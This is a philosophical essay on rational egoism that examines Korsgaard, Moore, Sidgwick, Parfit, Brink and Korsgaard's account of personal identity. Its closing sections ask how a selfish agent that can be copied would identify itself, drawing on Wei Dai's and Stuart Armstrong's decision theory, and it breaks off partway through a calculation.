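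The egoist may prefer to maximise objective satisfaction, which depends on whether the family thrives. But he then has to say what makes one total larger than another. He can't just count satisfied desires, since a happy marriage matters more to most people than twenty satisfied cravings for crisps, so he needs to give each desire a weight. He can't base the weight on how much satisfying the desire contributes to the person's happiness, because the total is supposed to measure that happiness. He can't base it on the pleasure that satisfying the desire would bring either, because how pleased we are should depend on how much the thing matters to us.

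He might weigh each project by how strong a reason there is to pursue it, so that a promise to a friend might outweigh an evening's comfort. This is sensible, but not egoistic. Korsgaard calls it the requirement of balancing, meaning that we should take account of how pursuing one project affects our others. A doctor who wants to cure malaria and also to bring up her children has to balance the two, however unselfish she is. Even prudence can be understood this way. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) describes a prudent life as one in which a person always acts to best coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires, which might include desires for other people's good.

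An agent can balance its projects without maximising anything. It maximises a total only if its reasons differ in weight alone. A lawyer, for example, might trade off evenings with friends against hours at work but refuse to reveal a client's secret for any number of pleasant evenings. She takes all her projects into account, but she has no common scale on which to add them up.

One could try to make balancing selfish by restricting which desires are balanced. Bernard Williams suggested that a desire is egoistic if the person appears in the description of what he wants, as in "I want that I be rich". Korsgaard replies that this picks out something closer to narcissism, since it includes a remorseful man's desire that he should suffer and a scientist's desire to be the one who cures cancer even if she gains nothing by it. If people also have other desires, the egoist still has to explain why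 reason would put the egoistic ones first. Someone who had only selfish desires would pursue her own good just by balancing them, but her selfishness would come from what she happened to want, not from reason.

The remaining possibility is to weigh desires by how intense they are. Korsgaard thinks this does give a recognisably egoistic principle, because what counts is how badly the agent wants each thing. But the egoist can no longer claim to be neutral about what is good, because he has adopted a theory on which a person's good is a sum of desires measured by how strongly they are felt. She traces this theory to the British empiricists of the eighteenth century. David Hume, for example, held that the satisfaction we get from a desire is proportional to its strength. Many people would reject this theory, since few smokers would conclude that a cigarette matters more than seeing their grandchildren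 grow up, even though the craving can feel far more urgent.

Korsgaard denies that any of this makes egoism incoherent. She concludes that egoists cannot defend it in their usual way, by saying that it is just means-end reasoning or that it requires no motive except desire. She thinks it has to rest on a rational intuition that happiness, as the empiricists conceived of it, is the good. She agrees with Nietzsche, who joked that the English are the only people who pursue happiness.

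### A Humean defence of prudence

Followers of Hume would accept much of this. Hume wrote that preferring one's own lesser good to one's greater good is not contrary to reason. His modern followers hold that reasons come from an agent's desires or values, and they explain prudence by people's present desires about the future. For example, you go to the dentist because you now want to avoid a toothache next month.

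This seems to answer Korsgaard's argument about motivation. Feeling tempted to stay at home shows that your fear of the drill gives you a motive not to go, but it doesn't show that the fear is your stronger motive. A calm, settled concern for your health may outweigh the fear once you think about it. Hume believed that people often mistake calm desires of this kind for reason.

The Humean view has some awkward consequences. Thomas Nagel imagined someone with a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow, and thought it clearly irrational to act on that desire. Humeans can't simply ignore present desires about the future, because their account of prudence depends on them. In *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon*, Maslen (2002) argues that the view, correctly understood, can account for both prudence and cases like this one. Piper reports another complaint in *Hume on Rational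 Final Ends*, that if rationality is only the efficient satisfaction of desires, some clearly irresponsible or unstable behaviour counts as rational.

Humeans can also answer the charge that nobody could violate their principle. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, replies to an earlier paper in which Korsgaard made this charge against means-end reasoning itself. He compares a principle that nobody could violate to the king in *The Little Prince*, who commands the sun to set when it was going to set anyway, but people can violate the instrumental principle without making a factual mistake. Hubin's example is Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother and keeps working at it, though she knows it is hopeless, to the detriment of everything else she values. John Broome has a more drastic case, of a man in a burning hotel who intends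 to live and knows that he must go through the window, but who sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him.

Korsgaard could still ask why anyone's ends provide reasons in the first place. Hubin answers with a comparison from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The standard metre bar in Paris was the test of whether other things were a metre long, so it made no sense to ask whether the bar itself was correct. In the same way, an action is rationally advisable for an agent if it serves what the agent ultimately values, and those values are neither advisable nor inadvisable in themselves. A pure egoist therefore needs no further justification to act rationally in this sense, but neither does anyone else. Hubin says he would urge committed Nazis to act against their reasons in this sense. His defence of means-end reasoning is good, but it gives self-interest no advantage over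 any other goal.

### Preferences without welfare

Economists can avoid the problem of weights by using preferences instead of felt intensity. Suppose Anna prefers a holiday in Rome to one at the seaside, and prefers the seaside to staying at home. Let Rome have a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a certain trip to the seaside and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of Rome and a 40 per cent chance of home, the seaside has a utility of 0.6. Economists cannot assign such a number for the lawyer who would not risk a client's secret at any odds, however good the evening on offer. But for agents willing to trade everything at some rate, the method provides weights that come from neither reasons nor intensity.

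Some economists go further and define preferences by choices. Amartya Sen objected that on this definition people can hardly fail to maximise their own utility unless they are inconsistent. Hubin thinks they can't fail even when their choices look inconsistent. He imagines a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. Arnold pays to move from the jacuzzi to the sauna, then to the pool, then back to the jacuzzi. He ends up where he started with three dollars less, just like someone whose circular preferences let others drain him of money. But Arnold has enjoyed his evening. If behaviour is our only evidence, we can always find preferences that explain it, so no behaviour counts as irrational. The theory must allow people's preferences to differ from their choices, so that people can violate it.

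A preference theory of this kind makes no claim about welfare, which is how it answers Korsgaard's claim that weights must come either from reasons or from intensity of desire. So it shows how balancing can take a maximising form, but it doesn't make balancing selfish, since the agent who dies giving its sister penicillin also maximises utility.

### Accepting a theory of the good

The egoist's best reply is probably to accept Korsgaard's conclusion, since Sidgwick's egoist already starts from a self-evident principle rather than from means-end reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism quotes a similar view that C. D. Broad set out on the egoist's behalf. On this view, equally pleasant states of mind are equally good whoever has them, but each of us is properly concerned only with our own.

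This egoist avoids most of Korsgaard's objections. He doesn't need to claim that addicts secretly want to be healthy. His principle isn't a tautology, because he can say what pleasure is without mentioning what reason favours. If only pleasure is good, Anna's desire to smoke doesn't count in its own right against the total, and he can weigh pleasures directly. He can also answer the devil that he should choose to believe the good news if doing so would give him the more pleasant life. Anyone who finds this appalling cares about something besides their own pleasure. An egoist who counts knowledge or real relationships as part of what is good for a person could refuse the delusion, but he would then have to say how much each is worth.

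Korsgaard would still call the position dogmatic. The egoist can reply that justifications have to stop somewhere, but Korsgaard thinks some stopping points are better than others. In a note to the lecture, she suggests that balancing is part of having a unified will, since without it a person would be "a mere heap of projects", each taking over in turn. She admits this is vague. But a person can have a will without maximising their own satisfaction, so the egoist can't use this defence.

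Skorupski (2001) gives the egoist some support by arguing that prudence is one of many principles of practical reason that are justified without being derived from anything else. But he also holds that such principles can be overridden. An agent that accepts prudence on this basis has to consider the other principles too, some of which may concern other people. To keep self-interest as its *only* terminal goal, it needs a reason to care about its own good at every time in its life and about nobody else's at any time.

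## Why one's own future should count and other people's good should not

An agent whose only terminal goal is its own good gives itself a status that it gives to nobody else. In the chapter "Hedonism" of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that nobody can defend this without contradiction, and that the contradiction appears once we ask what "my own good" means.

Moore argued that the goodness of a pleasure cannot belong to me, even if the pleasure does, any more than something can exist for one person only. If I call a pleasure my own good, I can only mean that my having it is good without qualification. But then everyone else has as much reason as I do to see that I get it. The egoist also says that each person should ultimately pursue only their own happiness. Moore took this to mean that each person's happiness is the only good thing there is. In a town of a thousand people,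 a thousand different things would each be the only good thing, which he called "an absolute contradiction".

Sidgwick had already suggested that an egoist can avoid this problem by saying that his happiness is the ultimate end *for him*, without saying that it is part of what is good for the world. Moore replied that "for him" might mean that only the egoist can have this happiness, that he does the most good overall by looking after it, that he happens to want it, or that it is somehow fitting for him to pursue it. He argued that none of these gives the egoist a reason to promote his happiness that other people lack.

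Fifth, the words can mean that the egoist's happiness gives a reason to him and to nobody else. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls such reasons agent-relative. An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone who could act on it. Suppose a school is on fire and a father runs in to look for his daughter. He has a reason to look for her first that the firefighters don't have. He can think so without believing that her life is worth more than the other children's, let alone that only her life has value.

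Moore has to reject the father's reason along with the egoist's, because he assumes that an action can be justified only by producing as much good as possible, no matter whose good it is. Anyone who grants this has already given up egoism, so the argument doesn't show that egoism contradicts itself. It also doesn't challenge the egoist's psychology, since Moore accepted that a man might care about nothing except his own happiness and denied only that this would justify his actions.

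### Sidgwick's dualism

If some reasons are relative and others are neutral, the two kinds can conflict. Sidgwick thought they do, because he found prudence and impartial benevolence equally self-evident. Philosophers call this conflict the dualism of practical reason, and Sidgwick called it the profoundest problem in ethics. He could not show from experience that doing the most good is always best for the person who does it. It would be if a God rewarded and punished people rightly, and Sidgwick ended his book by asking whether the need to reconcile duty and self-interest was reason enough to believe in such an arrangement.

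Moore thought that Sidgwick's appeal to God could not reconcile self-interest with the good of others, because two claims that contradict each other still do so when one action satisfies both. That is true of contradictions, but reasons can conflict without contradicting each other. A doctor who has promised to be home for dinner and has a patient in danger has a good reason to leave and a good reason to stay, and she can't act on both. If the patient recovers, she can go home, and nobody would say that her reasons had been inconsistent all along. Sidgwick's God would remove the conflict in much the same way, by making one action serve both ends.

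Sidgwick thought that if God does not exist, there is no truth about whether self-interested or impartial reasons are stronger. Parfit (2016), in *Conflicting reasons*, replies that there are such truths but that they are imprecise. In his view, impartial reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones, though people often have sufficient self-interested reasons to do what makes things go worse overall. Both philosophers therefore accept that a person's own good gives her reasons that it does not give to others. Neither thinks that these are her only reasons, so an agent whose only ultimate goal is self-interest would be ignoring the others.

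### Neutral about time, partial about people

The egoist needs a reason to ignore other people's good, but it is hard to find one that does not also undermine his concern for his own future. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) remarked that the egoist's view lacks a good name. Moralists attack it under the name "egoism", and Hume's followers under the name "prudence".

The view faces objections from two sides because it requires a person to give weight to her own future but not, for its own sake, to other people's good. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls it the Self-interest Theory, or S. According to S, each person's supreme rational aim is that her own life go as well as possible, and she acts irrationally if she does what she believes will be worse for her. One rival is full impartiality, on which everyone's good counts equally at every time. The other is the Present-aim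 Theory, or P, on which a person's reasons come from what she cares about when she acts.

Suppose you can give up 3 units of welfare now in either of two ways. If you *save*, you will gain 5 units in thirty years. If you *give*, someone else will gain 5 units and you will never get anything back. Both results are certain.

| | Save: lose 3 now, gain 5 yourself in thirty years | Give: lose 3 now, someone else gains 5 |
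|---|---|---|
| Self-interest Theory (S) | Required | Irrational |
| Present-aim Theory (P) | Depends on what you care about now | Depends on what you care about now |
| Full impartiality | Required | Required |

In each case, a loss of 3 units brings a gain of 5. On S, it matters a great deal who gets the 5 units, but it doesn't matter when they arrive. The other two views treat differences between people and differences in time the same way.

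Someone who is neutral about time can still take timing into account when it affects something else, as the philosopher David Brink explains in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010). If you had only an even chance of living another thirty years, saving would have an expected value of 2.5, so you should keep your 3. You might also think that a life that begins badly and ends well is better than one with the same events in reverse. You could then put off some good things without being biased towards the future, because the order would make your whole life better.

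Sidgwick thought that if the utilitarian has to explain why I should give up my happiness for someone else's, the egoist has to explain why I should give up a pleasure today for a bigger one later. He added that this question was especially hard to dismiss for those who accept Hume's view that the self is a series of experiences with no permanent "I" behind them. On that view, it is not obvious why a person now should care more about later experiences in the same series than about those in somebody else's.

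Parfit distinguishes two challenges to the self-interest theory (S). The first depends on what a person is, and Sidgwick could set it aside because he rejected Hume's view that there is no permanent self. The second depends only on the structure of S, so it would remain even if each of us had a permanent self.

### From prudence to altruism

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel modeled his argument for altruism on prudence. He started from a claim the egoist accepts, that if I know I will have a toothache next week, I have a reason to do something about it today, even if I feel no concern now about next week. Nagel explained this by arguing that I have reason to promote now whatever I will have reason to promote later. If I deny this, he thought, I fail to see the present as just one time among others.

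Nagel then made the same argument about people. If someone else has a toothache, there is a reason to relieve it, and if I think that reason doesn't apply to me, I am failing to see myself as just one person among others. Nagel called both failures "dissociation". If he was right, someone who agrees to save cannot treat other people's gains as irrelevant when deciding whether to give.

It is less clear how much concern for others the argument requires. A prudent person adds up the good and bad in her life and pursues the best total. Brink notes that Nagel was reluctant to add up benefits across people in the same way, though Brink thinks the parallel with time commits Nagel to doing so. Either view is a problem for the egoist, who has to show that other people's good gives him no reason at all.

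The egoist's best response is to explain prudence differently. He can say that next week's toothache gives me a reason because it will be *mine*. I can know that I am one person among billions without thinking that I should care about them all equally, just as I can know that my house is one of many on the street without thinking that I should pay my neighbours' mortgages. This is a good reply, and Parfit reports that Nagel later accepted that some reasons are relative.

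But someone who cares only about the present can say the same thing. She knows that today is one day among many, but can still ask why she should care about all those days equally.

### From "I" to "now"

Parfit developed this second line of attack. He imagines an exchange that begins with Hastings Rashdall, a utilitarian of Sidgwick's time, who asked how anyone who knew there was a whole could take the point of view of a part. The egoist answers that he is not the whole, and is asking what it is rational for *him* to do. A defender of the present-aim theory (P) then points out that the egoist is asking what it is rational for him to do *now*. If the egoist may decline to take everyone's point of view because it is not his, he may also decline to take the point of view of his whole life because it is not his present one.

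Parfit calls this the appeal to full relativity. Its weaker claim is that if a reason can apply to one person and not to others, it can also apply to that person at one time and not at others. Its stronger claim is that a theory of rationality must treat "I" and "now" in the same way. For example, an egoist who identifies his good with getting what he wants has to accept that "I can rationally ignore desires that are not mine". The corresponding claim about time is "I can rationally now ignore desires that are not mine now". P allows this, but S does not, because S requires him to give weight to what he will want in the future.

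Parfit admits that the analogy between times and people is only formal, since the two are not much alike, but he thinks ordinary feelings support it. Someone who has to do a ghastly job may wish that somebody else had to do it. Even if she knows she must do it at some point, she may also wish she didn't have to do it today.

Parfit agrees that living entirely in the moment would be absurd, but full relativity doesn't require it. Suppose you are in agony that will stop for ever in one minute. If you press a button, it will stop at once but return in a few minutes and last for fifty years. Someone who aimed only to improve her present state of mind would press the button. P doesn't imply that you should, because what you care about now can include the next fifty years. Parfit suspects that Sidgwick missed the strength of the objection to S because he confused P with the view that you should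 aim only to improve your present state of mind.

The bolder claim seems too strong, however, because Parfit has to make room for parents. He considers the ordinary moral belief that I should give special weight to my children's interests, which mentions "my" and says nothing about "now". He says that this is acceptable because my children cannot exist and fail to be my children, so adding "now" would make no difference. (A doctor's duties are different, since she has special obligations only to people who are *now* her patients.)

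An egoist could ask for the same exemption, saying that he gives special weight to the interests of the person he is. That person cannot exist without being him, so adding "now" makes no difference here either, and the person he is now has a whole life ahead of him. Parfit could reply that this assumes that what matters is the whole person, not the person at a time. But then the dispute is about persons, and we cannot settle it by appealing to the grammar of "I" and "now".

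### Poems, ideals and postponed pains

Parfit's more modest claim, that a reason can apply to someone at one time and not at another, is easier to support. He says that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later came to want something else. He then lost the desire, though he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile. If timing makes no difference to reasons, his old desire gives him a strong reason to write poems now, which is hard to believe. If he may ignore the desire because it is past, timing does make a difference, and the egoist needs a new explanation of why people must give full weight to desires they do not yet have.

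This objection applies only to egoists who identify a person's good with the satisfaction of her desires. Someone who thinks only pleasure is good can dismiss it, because writing poems now would not make Parfit's childhood any more pleasant.

Changes in a person's ideals cause a similar problem. Nagel describes a young man who values sex, risk and spontaneity but expects to value security, wealth and status in twenty years. If his good consists in getting what he wants over his whole life, he should weigh both sets of values equally, and so perhaps refuse to sign a petition that might embarrass his older self. But he may think the later values are contemptible, and Parfit argues that it would be irrational for him to give what he believes is worthless the same weight as what he believes is worthwhile.

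The egoist might say that the young man is being arrogant, since his older self could be the wiser one. Parfit replies that if this is a good reason to take his older self's values seriously, it is also a good reason to take other people's values seriously, because they could be wiser too. So humility doesn't lead to S. Sauchelli, in *Introduction to the Collection*, mentions a related worry of the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who thinks that prudence gives the right answer about less important goods but can seem alienating when it tells people to abandon projects they value deeply for projects they have yet to take up. (Some future desires exist only because of what the agent chooses now, and these raise difficulties of their own.)

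Parfit's character Proximus is the test case for an egoist who cares about pleasure and pain. Proximus cares more about the near future simply because it is near. Suppose he must choose between a pain of 4 today and a pain of 6 in a year, and he cares half as much about anything a year away. The later pain counts as 3 to him, so he chooses it, even though he knows it will be worse.

Many philosophers since Plato have thought that people like Proximus fail to imagine distant pains vividly enough. Parfit proposed a test in which volunteers would imagine a pain and a pleasure as fully as they could, then learn which would come first, and then decide whether to have both. They would know that a pill would make them forget the decision, so they wouldn't need to consider the dread of waiting. Parfit expected that some would still choose differently depending on whether the pain came now or in a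 year. If so, their bias could not come from a failure of imagination.

S implies that Proximus is irrational. The obvious argument for this is that a pain will hurt just as much in a year as it would today. But it would also hurt just as much if somebody else felt it. Parfit calls this kind of argument suicidal, because an egoist who uses it against Proximus gives the altruist an argument against egoism. To avoid this, the egoist has to explain why it matters who feels a pain but not when they feel it.

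### Pains on future Tuesdays

P would be easy to dismiss if it treated every desire as equally good, and some versions come close to this. On the instrumental version, people have most reason to do what best fulfils their present desires, whatever those are. On the deliberative version, they have most reason to do what they would want to do if they knew the facts and thought clearly. Parfit prefers the Critical Present-aim Theory, on which some desires are open to rational criticism even when they involve no mistake about the facts, and others may be rationally required.

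Parfit's main example is a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone, but beforehand he would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that he will be the one who suffers and that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar. Parfit objects that the man prefers the worse pain for no reason.

Parfit imagines two more men who draw arbitrary lines. One cares fully about the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that, so he would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven months. The other gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his house, but does nothing for people a quarter of a mile further out.

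Parfit thinks that a person with no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational, and that caring more about oneself is not irrational either. He does not say that the egoist, too, draws an arbitrary line by drawing it around himself. There is at least an intelligible difference between my pain and yours, since I feel mine directly and can only learn about yours, whereas a mile marker marks no comparable difference between the people on either side of it.

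The Critical Present-aim Theory may therefore give no grounds for criticising a pure egoist. If she now cares only about how her own life goes, and cares about all of it equally, she best fulfils her present aims by following the Self-interest Theory. She would be open to criticism only if reason requires people to care about something else as well. Some philosophers hold that reason requires concern for the needs of others, but Parfit leaves this question open.

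Parfit rejects the claim that self-interest is supremely rational, so that it is irrational to care as much about anything else. Suppose he chooses a painful death that will save several other people. He knows all the facts and is doing what he most wants to do. He also knows that if he let them die, he would not be haunted by remorse and the rest of his life would be well worth living. On the self-interest theory (S), his choice is irrational. Parfit thinks that his desire to save them is at least as rational as a desire for his own good. He says the same about an artist who wants above all to produce a masterpiece, or a scientist who wants to make a fundamental discovery, even at some cost to her own welfare.

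This argument relies little on the idea that reasons depend on *present* aims. Parfit points out that the Critical Present-aim Theory would coincide with S if one added the claim that reason requires everyone to care most about their own good. The disagreement is about whether to add this claim. One can also explain why Proximus should see the dentist without accepting S, because the Critical Present-aim Theory can require people to care equally about every part of their own lives, provided that they may care even more about other things.

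### Compensation

Brink appeals to compensation to defend being neutral about time but partial about people. If you give up 3 units of good now to gain 5 later, you are automatically compensated, because the gain is yours. If a stranger gains the 5 instead, you are compensated only if the stranger returns the favour. This would explain why prudence requires you to save but does not require you to give.

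The idea comes from critics of utilitarianism, such as John Rawls and Robert Nozick. Nozick observed that a person may sensibly accept some pain now to avoid more pain later, but that society is not a single person who can accept a loss to some members for the sake of a gain to others. Each member has only one life, and someone else's gain does not make up for that member's loss.

Someone who cares only about the present will say that a pension comes too late to compensate you for going without a holiday this year. If your present self and your later self are as distinct as two people, then the one who goes without the holiday gets nothing back.

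One of Brink's answers is that if each part of a life deserves separate consideration, perhaps we should share benefits among the parts or give priority to whichever part is worst off. Either approach would still require taking every part seriously, including the distant ones, and would not excuse Proximus.

He also doubts that parts of people are the right things to compensate. A person at a single instant does not last long enough to do anything or to receive anything in return. Longer stretches overlap. This morning belongs to this week, to your thirties and to many other stretches of your life, so if you make a sacrifice this morning, there is no definite answer as to which of them bore the loss. Your whole life is the obvious unit, and many of the things people value, such as raising a family or finishing a long project, take up a large part of a life.

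Brink compares a person to a nation to explain how your whole life can be making a choice when most of it is not happening yet. A nation can sign a treaty while most of its citizens are asleep, because a few officials act on behalf of all of them. In the same way, you can act today on behalf of the person whose life stretches over eighty years.

I think Brink's argument doesn't prove that S is true, but it does answer the charge that it is arbitrary to count one's own future and not other people's good. Brink has identified a difference between saving and giving that most people recognise and care about. The difference explains why your own future has a special claim on you, but it doesn't follow that nothing else has any claim. Nozick was objecting to *forcing* people to bear losses for the sake of others, and someone can agree with him while admiring a person who volunteers. Parfit's rescuer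 knows that his sacrifice won't be compensated, and he isn't making it for compensation. To show that he is irrational, the egoist would have to assume that a sacrifice can be justified only by a benefit to the person who makes it, which is very close to assuming egoism.

### Whether the egoist owes an explanation

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, doubts that the egoist needs an argument like Brink's. Every theory of rationality treats some differences as important and others as unimportant. Parfit, for instance, gives pain a rational importance that he would not give to the smell of eucalyptus, and he offers no argument for this; he just finds it obvious. Someone who finds S equally obvious can say, also without argument, that it matters who gets a benefit but not when.

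Adams is right that justifications have to end somewhere, and this weakens the structural objection considerably. A view can be neutral about one thing and partial about another without being inconsistent. But if egoists may rely on what seems obvious to them, so may their critics, and it seems obvious to most people that someone who dies to save several others need not be irrational. Adams rejects S for this reason. He finds Parfit's simple appeal to such cases more convincing than the elaborate arguments about time, though Parfit later said that the appeal "hardly deserves the name" of an argument.

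An agent that merely has self-interest as its goal is in a better position than a philosopher who defends S, because the agent does not have to claim that the rescuer made a mistake. Neither Moore's argument nor the appeal to full relativity shows that such an agent is confused. But the agent has no proof that ignoring other people is rational.

### What would have to be true of persons

The compensation reply works only if the person who benefits in thirty years is the same person who bears the loss today, in a sense strong enough for the later gain to make up for the loss. Sidgwick believed this. He took the distinction between individuals to be fundamental, and the egoist needs the unity of a single life to be just as real.

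S also requires that this unity be the same throughout a life. If your tie to your future consists of memories, intentions and character traits, you are tied much more strongly to next week than to your old age. Parfit argues that it could then be rational to care less about your old age because you are less closely connected with it, rather than because it is distant. Brink replies that you have equal reason to care about next week and your old age simply because both are parts of your life.

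Finally, there has to be a fact about where one person ends and another begins. *Personal identity and the irrelevance of self-interest* uses cases in which personal identity seems to break down to argue that people cannot rationally give their own interests special weight. If a person could divide into two, for example, it would be hard to say which of the resulting people should receive the benefits she had saved for herself.

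## What counts as the agent itself

An agent that cares only about its own good needs a rule for deciding which future beings are itself. People rarely notice using such a rule, because each of us keeps one body for life. Whether we define a person as a body, a set of memories or an immortal soul, the woman who paid into a pension is the woman who collects it. But when one person becomes two, these definitions give different answers about who is the original person.

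Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) took the standard case from the philosopher David Wiggins. Suppose a surgeon divides Clara's brain and puts each half into a new body. Both people who wake up, Left and Right, have her character and seem to remember her life. Either Clara has died, or she is one of them, or she is both.

Parfit rejected the first answer because people have survived the loss of half their brain. Clara would survive if only one half of her brain were successfully transplanted, so it is hard to see why the success of both transplants would kill her. The second answer fails because Left and Right start out exactly alike, and nothing makes Clara one of them rather than the other. Parfit did not think the third answer absurd. He imagined disconnecting the halves of his own brain during a maths exam, using each to try a different method, and then reuniting them. But Left and Right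 never reunite. They might live at opposite ends of the earth, and if one shot the other in a duel, we wouldn't know whether to call it murder or suicide.

Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, not whether Clara is Left or Right. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that connect a person today with a person later, and Clara has it with both Left and Right. Parfit compared regarding the operation as death to refusing a drug that would double your remaining years because you think it would kill you, except that Clara's extra years run at the same time.

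If Parfit is right, Clara has the same grounds for caring about Left and Right as for caring about herself tomorrow. But an egoist also needs to know how far this concern extends. Parfit imagined beings who divide again and again. The founder of such a line is continuous with every descendant, but by the fourth generation there may be none of the direct links Parfit called "connectedness", such as a memory of the founder's life or an intention the founder formed. An egoist who goes by continuity will provide for every descendant, while one who goes by connectedness will provide mainly for the first few generations. Parfit suspected that connectedness matters more, though he admitted he had not shown this for people like us.

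According to a rival description, Clara was never one person, because Left and Right both existed before the operation and shared a body. In his lecture notes, deRosset (2023) compares them to two highways that share a stretch of road and then separate. Parfit objected that such descriptions change our concept of a person. DeRosset is not sure that they do, and the answer affects what Clara should want.

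### One body and one life

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard replied that we have practical reasons to think of ourselves as lasting agents even if no deep fact makes us so. She first considered what unifies an agent at a single moment. After surgeons cut the nerves between the halves of one man's brain, he tried to hug his wife with one arm and shove her away with the other. The two halves share one body, so they have to settle on one course of action. Anyone with conflicting desires has to do the same.

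Most of what people care about also takes time. A medical student needs whoever occupies her body in ten years to practise medicine, and that person needs her to study now. Korsgaard therefore reversed the usual order of explanation: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She also argued that even a trivial choice commits the chooser to some stretch of the future, so there is no merely present self who could ask why it should cooperate with later selves.

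Korsgaard made her argument conditional on present technology. Nagel had imagined a society that replaces each person over thirty with a replica once a year, and Korsgaard accepted that the series of replicas could be one person, because it could carry out one set of plans. Several copies alive at the same time would not be one person, because they need not lead a common life. Left and Right are therefore two agents. They could become one if they adopted a way to make decisions together, as citizens do when they form a state. Korsgaard thought agents come in many sizes and include corporations.

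This answer works for most people, since it gives them a reason to care about the next decade without first settling what a person is, but it helps the pure egoist less. The medical student's plans connect her to her future, but they are plans to treat patients. The egoist's only ultimate plan is to promote her own good, and she can't start on it until she knows whose good counts as her own. Acting with other people as one agent doesn't make their good mine either, since business partners can run a firm together for years and still fight over the profits. The course notes *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity* (1999) raise a related worry, that practical conclusions seem to presuppose some theoretical ones. For example, the student can plan to be a doctor only if she believes that she will still exist then.

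### Pointing at oneself

Computer programs are easy to copy, so anyone building a selfish one would have to specify whom it should care about. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, considered how to do this in *Where do selfish values come from?* One way is to give the program a detailed description of itself and have it promote the good of whatever fits the description. Humans can't work like this, because nobody is born with such a description in their brain.

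A commenter on the essay suggested that a pointer would be enough. A file offset, for example, is a number that tells a computer where to find data on its disk. If you move the number to another computer, it refers to different data, but if you move the whole computer, it still refers to the same data. In the same way, "my welfare" can refer to the welfare of whoever is doing the thinking, so every baby could start life with the same instruction and each would end up caring about a different person.

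But if you copy the whole computer, you get two offsets, each referring to a different disk. Suppose an engineer will copy an agent tomorrow, and its successors, Left and Right, will have its £200 savings between them. Each successor's welfare is the square root of the money it gets, so each extra pound adds less than the last. If they split the money equally, each has a welfare of √100 = 10, for a total of 20. If one takes everything, its welfare is √200, or about 14.1, and the other's is 0.

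Today the agent regards both successors as its own future, so it prefers the equal split by 20 to 14.1. Tomorrow Left will care only about itself and will prefer to take everything, by 14.1 to 10. Right will likewise prefer to take everything. The agent knows this in advance. Its goal will still be worded "as much welfare for me as possible", but the ranking of the options will change because "me" will refer to only one successor.

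The discussion under Wei Dai's essay has an even simpler case. One of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist hopes this copy will choose the 2 units, but if the copy is an egoist too, it will take the 1. If both copies get this choice, each ends up with 1 unit when both could have had 2. Parfit had described a similar difficulty in a footnote. A man torn between duty and desire might hope that after dividing, one successor would do his duty while the other did as he liked. But the successor who was supposed to do his duty would face the same dilemma.

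Whether this counts as inconsistency depends partly on how many people there were at the start. If Left and Right shared a body all along, as on the highway view, then neither knew which one he was. Each would have favoured the equal split as insurance, because a certain 10 is better than an even chance of 14.1 or nothing, which is worth about 7.1 on average. Someone who insures his house and later wishes he had kept the premium has not changed his values. But if there was one agent who cared about both successors, then its single goal has become two different goals, and no new evidence explains the change.

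### What commitment changes

An agent that foresees this will want to stop its successors from fighting over the money. It would pay a lawyer up to £100 to enforce an equal split, since two successors with £50 each have the same total welfare as one with £200. The lawyer doesn't change anyone's goal, so Left still wants all the money but can't get it.

The agent could avoid the lawyer's fee by rewriting its goal so that each successor cares equally about both. Left would then give up 4.1 units of its own welfare so that Right could have 10. This solves the problem, but Left now cares about someone else for that person's own sake, at least if "self" still refers to whoever is doing the thinking.

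The agent could reply that it has only made its goal more precise, to cover "every successor of the agent that had the £200". This goal is the same before and after the copying. But a loyal accountant could have it too, and would divide the money the same way. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay made a similar point, that concern for a particular individual can be a stable goal for an agent that is *not* that individual. Wei Dai replied that by selfishness he meant concern for an individual who happens to be oneself. This reference to oneself makes the goal unstable when the agent divides.

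Wei Dai also described an agent that starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation, until it cares only about itself. Such an agent would want to freeze its values before they narrowed further. A human in its position might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and return to his original, unselfish values. This way out of egoism works only for agents that began by caring about everyone, because someone who has cared only about himself from birth has no impartial values to return to.

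### Two prices for a ticket

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first proposed, is another way to get the successors to act as the original agent would have wanted. It holds that an agent should follow the policy that was best before it learned its situation. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after it sees tails. For the same reason, an updateless Left would share the savings, because sharing was the best policy before the copying.

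But the theory requires a utility for every possible outcome, and ordinary selfishness doesn't provide one. The essay *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* illustrates this with a simple case. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, and on tails it creates two, in identical rooms. Nobody can tell whether anyone else exists. Each person can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and must decide the most they would pay for it.

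Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, showed that a selfish person could give either of two answers. Call the two possible people Jack and Roger, and let the price be x. On tails both exist, and on heads the machine is equally likely to create either. If Jack doesn't care about worlds in which he doesn't exist, he counts a gain of 1 − x on tails, a loss of x on heads if he is the one in the room, and nothing if Roger is:

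0.5(1 − x) − 0.25x = 0.5 − 0.75x

This is positive as long as the ticket costs less than two-thirds of a dollar. But since Jack and Roger are exactly alike, Jack might regard whoever exists on heads as himself. He then counts the loss in every heads world:

0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x = 0.5 − x

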